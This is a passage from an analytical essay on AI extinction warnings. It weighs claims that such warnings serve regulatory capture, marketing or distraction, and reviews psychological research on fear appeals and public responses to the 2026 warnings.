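Amodei met part of Karpf's objection on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a law requiring risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he also suggested letting the government block training or releases, and making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Sacks again called this "regulatory capture", saying the requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would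 be unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses use.

A company could gain from a rule that costs it money. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. A lab with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a startup with $40 million would spend half. The rule might therefore leave the lab with fewer competitors.

This argument depends on whom the law covers. Amodei was writing about frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, and a law limited to those models would cost most startups nothing. It could still discourage a newcomer from trying to catch up with the leaders. Sacks's worry about small models also has some basis. As VandeHei and Allen point out, safety advocates have long warned about small models that anyone can download and alter. Those advocates might press for a law that covers such models too.

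Amodei's position on liability counts against the charge of regulatory capture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that obeying an AI law should not protect companies from lawsuits and that states should be free to go further in most areas. A company seeking legal protection would be unlikely to ask for that. But Anthropic has been inconsistent about state laws. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that in October Anthropic produced a bill that would have let federal rules override state laws, a step it had broadly opposed, and that one of its officials later retracted parts of the bill. Anthropic told her that it opposed overriding state laws unless rigorous federal rules were in place.

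### Does fear sell?

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, compares AI companies to the tobacco industry in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026). In December 1953, cigarette executives met to discuss evidence against their product. They decided to ask for more research rather than attack the findings directly, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives protect themselves in a new way, by playing up future catastrophes, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes seem small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made.

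His evidence is mostly about timing. In 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, industry leaders began warning of extinction. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated their warning and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Within months, he says, she was pushing to weaken the Act. He thinks executives probably noticed that the story worked and kept telling it, and he doubts they planned this at a secret meeting.

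The timing fits Kayser-Bril's account, but AI had also improved dramatically that year, which would have given officials new worries anyway. His account also conflicts with that of Sacks, who accuses the companies of using fear to bring about regulation, while Kayser-Bril accuses them of using it to prevent regulation. A company could want some rules and not others, but anyone who makes both accusations should say what a lab could do that would be evidence against those charges. Otherwise they can accuse a lab of capture if it supports a law and of distraction if it doesn't.

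Kayser-Bril makes a stronger case about the open letter of March 2023, in which Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models. He writes that none of the executives who signed the letter kept to the moratorium. That is a fair criticism of Musk but not evidence against Amodei, who says that slowing down made little sense then because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

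Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, focuses more on the effect of the warnings than on anyone's intentions. The AI industry has spent hundreds of billions of dollars and must persuade people that its products are extraordinary. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he argues that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction, and that if AI can wipe out civilization, "it can surely handle some work emails".

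Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replies that the danger and the financial rewards can both be real, and that warnings help to sell AI whether that is "intentional or not". His argument can therefore hold even if the people issuing the warnings are completely sincere.

It is less clear whether extinction warnings help sell AI. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Companies apparently prefer to show customers everyday uses, such as organizing a book club. Talk of extinction may still impress investors, whose returns depend on what the technology becomes.

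### How much a motive matters

A roofer who profits from repairs can still be right that the roof is failing. A homeowner who can climb up and look has no need to think about the roofer's motives, but one who can't has to decide how far to trust him. What matters is how much more likely he is to give the warning if it is true than if it is false:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of warning if true ÷ chance of warning if false)

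Suppose the homeowner starts out thinking there is a 10% chance the roof is failing. An inspector with nothing to sell would report a failing roof 80% of the time if it was failing and 10% if it was sound. His warning should raise her estimate to 47%. A roofer short of work might report a failing roof 90% of the time if it was failing and 60% if it was sound, so his warning should raise her estimate only to 14%.

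A self-interested motive thus makes a warning weaker evidence of danger, but it does not make the warning evidence of safety. The motive also has no bearing on facts the hearer can check for herself. Independent evaluators matter because reports from people whom the labs could not pressure would let the public rely less on Amodei's word. Sacks has questioned whether METR, the evaluator Amodei named as an example, is independent, and Karpf shares his doubts.

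The accounts of motive also make different predictions:

| Main reason for the warnings | Who should warn | How companies should act |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory capture | Leading labs and their allies | Back rules that hurt rivals more than themselves |
| Advertising | Anyone with AI to sell | Warn loudly without slowing down |
| Sincere belief | People inside and outside the industry | Accept some losses to reduce the danger |

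Some industry leaders dismiss fears about AI, which would be surprising if extinction warnings were simply good for business. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for training large models, told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid. But in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

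Neither commercial account explains well why people outside the AI companies issue warnings. Yoshua Bengio is a university professor, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Academics can gain attention or funding from alarming claims, but they do not profit from keeping startups out of the market.

Employees who resign are harder to judge, because they may keep shares in the company. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". If so, an accusation of gambling with people's lives was a strange message for a company about to sell shares to the public.

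The letter that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026 is weaker evidence. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei, Clark and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). But Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and it did not call on anyone to slow down yet, so their staff risked little by signing it. Employees' private worries are stronger evidence. VandeHei and Allen write that many at both companies believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones.

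### What the warnings cost

Innocenti argued about political speeches that a warning carries more weight when the speaker visibly has something to lose. Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* that by December 2025 Amodei was in Washington trying to repair relations with the White House. In October 2026 Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, wrote to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary". Curi found that even officials who favor AI wanted the industry's leaders to stop talking about catastrophe. This backlash makes it less likely that the warnings are only a tactic, although a company might accept the backlash if it expected to gain more from regulation or publicity.

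Anthropic's response to the danger is mixed evidence on whether its warnings are self-serving. Amodei said the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. He called this "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to build better ones. That is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to impose on everyone. A company that feared falling behind might choose a short wait for itself and a longer one for all, but so might a company that wanted credit for caution while giving up little.

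Karpf had complained in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic sold its shares in November, less than two weeks before the second essay. Curi also reports that Amodei attended a meeting with Trump in late September without disclosing incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials about the incidents on October 8 and said it had briefed them once its reviews were complete. One official accused it of "hiding the ball". When a company is slow to report its failures, the public has less reason to trust its warnings.

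However, continuing to build AI doesn't prove that the warnings are insincere. Amodei argues that if careful companies stopped, authoritarian states or reckless competitors would build it anyway. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety whom Albergotti quotes, accepts that Anthropic's employees are worried but calls its mission hypocritical, because its example makes building AI seem acceptable for everyone. He is objecting to Anthropic's strategy, which its employees could sincerely believe in even if it is wrong.

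### The fear of losing to China

Opponents of regulation also appeal to fear. In October 2025, the week he accused Anthropic of fearmongering, Sacks told an audience in San Francisco that China was the only other country with the talent, resources and expertise to "basically beat us in AI". According to Nolan, he has argued that a patchwork of state laws could make the United States lose the race. In Walton's terms, this is an ordinary argument from a feared consequence. It holds that states should not regulate AI because China will win if they do.

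Sacks has motives as well. He was a venture capitalist before he joined the administration, and light regulation suits both technology investors and the president he serves. He also gives up little by issuing his warning about China, since it supports a policy he already favors. By the standard he applies to Anthropic, listeners should give his word less weight and look at the evidence on how close China is, how much a given state law would slow American labs, and whether there are other ways to stay ahead. Amodei, for instance, wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China.

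Amodei's own warnings about China deserve the same scrutiny. He says democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, which gives Anthropic a reason to keep building a technology it calls dangerous. The export controls he supports would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

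## What frightening messages do to the people who hear them

A sincere warning can still do harm. It might frighten people so badly that they stop listening, or distract them from problems AI is already causing. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on frightening messages, most of them about health, and since 2024 a few researchers have tested messages about AI extinction.

### Danger control and fear control

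Organizations that try to change people's habits disagree about whether frightening messages work. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favors them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, an anti-drug group, considers them ineffective, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*.

In *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), the communication researcher Kim Witte offered an explanation for the mixed results. In her "extended parallel process model", people who hear a warning first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If they feel threatened, they then judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action works and whether they can carry it out.

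People who feel threatened but capable try to control the danger. Someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will wear it to the beach. People who feel threatened and helpless try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, applied the model to a range of public dangers:

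| Perceived threat | Perceived efficacy | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High or low | Ignore the message | Radon gas in homes |
| High | High | Control the danger | Safety on construction sites |
| High | Low | Control their fear | Living next to a nuclear reactor |

In 1988 US officials urged most households to test for radon, which causes lung cancer. The test was cheap and simple, but few people responded, partly because they assumed their homes were safer than average.

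The model also predicts that people with moderate confidence in a remedy become more willing to act as the threat grows, until the threat seems too big for the remedy and they give up.

After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, European governments tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. But in a poll near two French nuclear sites, only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened. Witte concludes that officials had talked about the threat when people wanted to hear about efficacy.

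### What the experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest review of the evidence, combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and more than 27,000 people. On average, frightening messages had a modest effect, moving attitudes, intentions and behavior 0.29 standard deviations toward what the message recommended. The average person who saw a frightening message ended up closer to the recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the messages had done nothing.

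Some messages did better than others:

| Comparison | Stronger effect | Weaker effect |
|---|---|---|
| Message with or without a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| One-time action, such as a vaccination, or a repeated one, such as exercise | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Message stressing both severity and personal risk, or neither | 0.39 | 0.12 |

In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages worked no better or worse than moderately frightening ones.

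Tannenbaum and colleagues also looked for conditions under which fear appeals backfire and found none. This finding is about averages, and fear appeals did backfire in some individual samples. In one experiment on bulimia, a frightening message had a negative effect (−0.60) without reassurance about getting help and a large positive effect (1.40) with it. Each figure comes from only 22 people, but Witte's model predicts this pattern.

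Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, had reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They blamed the conflicting results on flawed methods and analyzed only the studies they considered proper tests of the theory. In those studies, threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high. They advised campaigners to use threats only if pilot studies show that the message raises efficacy.

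The two reviews agree that efficacy matters but disagree about messages that leave it out. Peters, Ruiter and Kok had little evidence, since their estimate for high efficacy rests on six comparisons. Tannenbaum's team had far more data, but they mixed behavior with attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change. A message can also leave out efficacy without making people feel helpless. Smokers already know that quitting is good for them, and Witte expects people to rely on such knowledge when a message offers no advice.

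Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, analyzed 158 comparisons with nearly 20,000 participants to find out which kind of reassurance helps. Messages that said the recommended action works had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that didn't say whether it works. Telling people they could carry out the action made no clear difference, but only one experiment had varied that kind of reassurance on its own, so the analysis may underestimate its effect.

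### From health to AI

About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's review were about health, where people can usually do something to protect themselves. A smoker who quits lowers her own risk of cancer. Someone who fears extinction from AI can sign a petition or write to a legislator, but AI companies will probably carry on regardless. Here the threat is high and efficacy is low, as for people who live near a reactor, so Witte's model predicts denial and avoidance.

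However, the model fits political dangers poorly in one respect. Witte counts angry protest against a reactor as a way of controlling fear. But if only governments and companies can reduce a danger, protest may be one of the few ways ordinary people can help control it.

Environmental messages are probably the closest comparison to AI extinction warnings in these reviews, since pollution also calls for collective action. Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of just 0.06 for them, compared with 0.55 for messages about cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 0.24 for messages about the environment and society. The 0.06 and 0.24 figures both rest on about a dozen samples, so they suggest at most that fear appeals may work less well for shared dangers than for personal ones.

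The research suggests that people who warn about AI should say what would reduce the danger and why it would work, which would also answer Walton's critical question about prevention. The 2023 extinction statement stresses how bad the outcome would be but names no specific action. In Tannenbaum's review, messages that stressed only severity shifted attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behavior.

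This advice is harder to follow in warnings about AI than in warnings about tetanus. A doctor can truthfully say that the vaccine works, but nobody knows how much a ban on more capable models would reduce the risk of extinction. A campaigner who promised that a ban would save everyone might persuade more people but would overstate the evidence.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

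The *Nature* editorial that Price criticized in 2023 said that talk of AI doomsday distracts from the harms AI does today, such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024.

In the experiment, some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much each would matter.

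The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than extinction regardless of what they read. The best evidence that the headlines distract from present harms came from the second experiment, where people who read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. When they repeated the test with a larger sample, the difference was small and in the opposite direction.

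This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people forget about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, because each participant read the headlines once and answered immediately. Hoes put the finding more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of" attention to present ones.

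Critics can also reply that they have always worried mainly about institutions, not individual readers. A person can be concerned about two things at once, but a legislature has limited time and a research funder has a limited budget. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks, though the committee did not rule out a catastrophe.

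In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct this institutional version as the claim that talk of extinction attracts investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to steer discussion toward the future and leads politicians to steer legislation the same way. Together, these effects supposedly lead people to neglect present harms.

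They find little support for any of the steps. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear does. Executives in tobacco and energy also dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

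Newsom's record is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that extinction has taken over lawmaking, but it is one example from one state. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that organizations working on AI ethics have kept their funding, but those groups might have received more if nobody had been talking about extinction. A better test would track budgets and legislative time over several years. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. Risto Uuk, one of the coauthors, has a stake in the answer because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

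### Do they move people to act?

Some people who take the danger seriously think that talking about extinction is a poor way to win support. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes (jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction). Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

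Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. They did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked them fourth.

A forced choice like this shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them work. Suppose 5% of people would sign a petition without seeing any message, 20% would sign after reading about extinction and 30% after reading about jobs. Extinction would rank below jobs even though it had quadrupled signatures. The winning message could also have no effect. To find out whether a message works, researchers would need a control group and a count of who signed. They would also need to measure fear, since a message can rank low because it is frightening or because it is not frightening enough.

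The participants' choices may not predict what they would do, either. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a reason for political action. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues work in advocacy, two of them at the Seismic Foundation, and they want the public to demand stronger regulation. They accept that AI could cause extinction, so they have no obvious motive to play down the danger. But they have a strategy to defend, because they hope anger about everyday harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which could also guard against a catastrophe.

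They suggest that extinction messages fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers outside their experience. They acknowledge they have not tested these explanations on AI. The older research only weakly supports the explanation about death. In Tannenbaum's review, messages that used the word "death" had a smaller same-day effect than messages that did not (0.16 against 0.34), but that effect was still positive, and the difference was not statistically significant.

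They also discuss an exception, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that changed public attitudes although nobody had lived through such a war. They reply that many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. Another possibility is that a two-hour film can make an unfamiliar disaster feel real in a way that a single sentence cannot.

A longer presentation did have some effect at Harvard on March 11, 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.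 The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies continued largely unimpeded.

The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answers, but newcomers to the subject were the most likely to raise theirs:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
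| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The result for experts depends on two people who lowered their estimates. The whole audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, its average estimate was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023, and 93% of its members already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority.

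The survey had no control group, and Soares was studying the effect of his own talk. People who have just listened to a speaker may also feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. Kestin and Soares discuss most of these problems. Their survey suggests that an hour of argument can change how newcomers see the danger, at least for that evening. They did not ask whether anyone felt afraid or planned to do anything about it.

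### Why the warning of September 2026 spread

In November 2025, Trippenbach's team pointed out that three years of prominent warnings had produced no mass movement, and that few people were searching online for "AI extinction". Ten months later, Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg's *Fortune* article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) compares it with similar posts by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Leike's post had 6.1 million views, and Sharma's had about 1 million in its first 48 hours.

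Lichtenberg puts most weight on timing, though he also notes that Coxon's colleagues backed him publicly. He does not think Coxon had a better argument. Coxon was addressing people who already had a grievance against the AI industry. Over the previous months, Americans had turned against data centers, the huge computing facilities that AI depends on. By September, 77% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about rising electricity rates, and other polls found that more than 70% opposed having a data center nearby.

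This would fit Trippenbach's theory that everyday complaints lead to larger ones. But it is an explanation after the fact, based on a handful of cases. Polls show opinion on data centers turning in February and March 2026, just when Sharma's warning attracted relatively little attention. Worrying about an electricity bill is also very different from worrying about the end of humanity.

Lichtenberg offers another explanation, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade". People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. A cascade can start for trivial reasons, such as which accounts happen to share a post first, and it can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. We therefore can't tell from the size of Coxon's audience whether he was right.

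His post does refute the idea that the public will not pay attention to talk of extinction. But a view may mean only that the post appeared on someone's screen, and one person can account for several views. Lichtenberg himself confuses views with accounts, giving the figure first as 100 million views and then as "over 100 million accounts". Neither figure measures how many people believed Coxon or took action, such as writing to a legislator.

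Politicians did respond within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development. A warning may therefore influence policy through a few powerful people without first creating a mass movement. A survey of which messages ordinary voters find most compelling would not measure that influence.

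### Despair and violence

A more serious accusation is that extinction warnings drive people to despair or even violence. Witte's model gives some reason to worry about despair, since it predicts that people who feel threatened and helpless will give up on averting the danger. The finding that fear appeals do not backfire offers little reassurance, because Tannenbaum's team looked at whether people moved toward or away from the recommended action. Someone can support a ban on superintelligence and still lose sleep or abandon plans to have children.

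Experiments of this size are even less suited to detecting violence. If a warning drove one reader in a million to attack someone, a study of 10,800 people would almost certainly include no such reader, but an audience of 100 million would include about a hundred. Researchers would have to look at actual attacks and threats and establish what part the warnings played in each.
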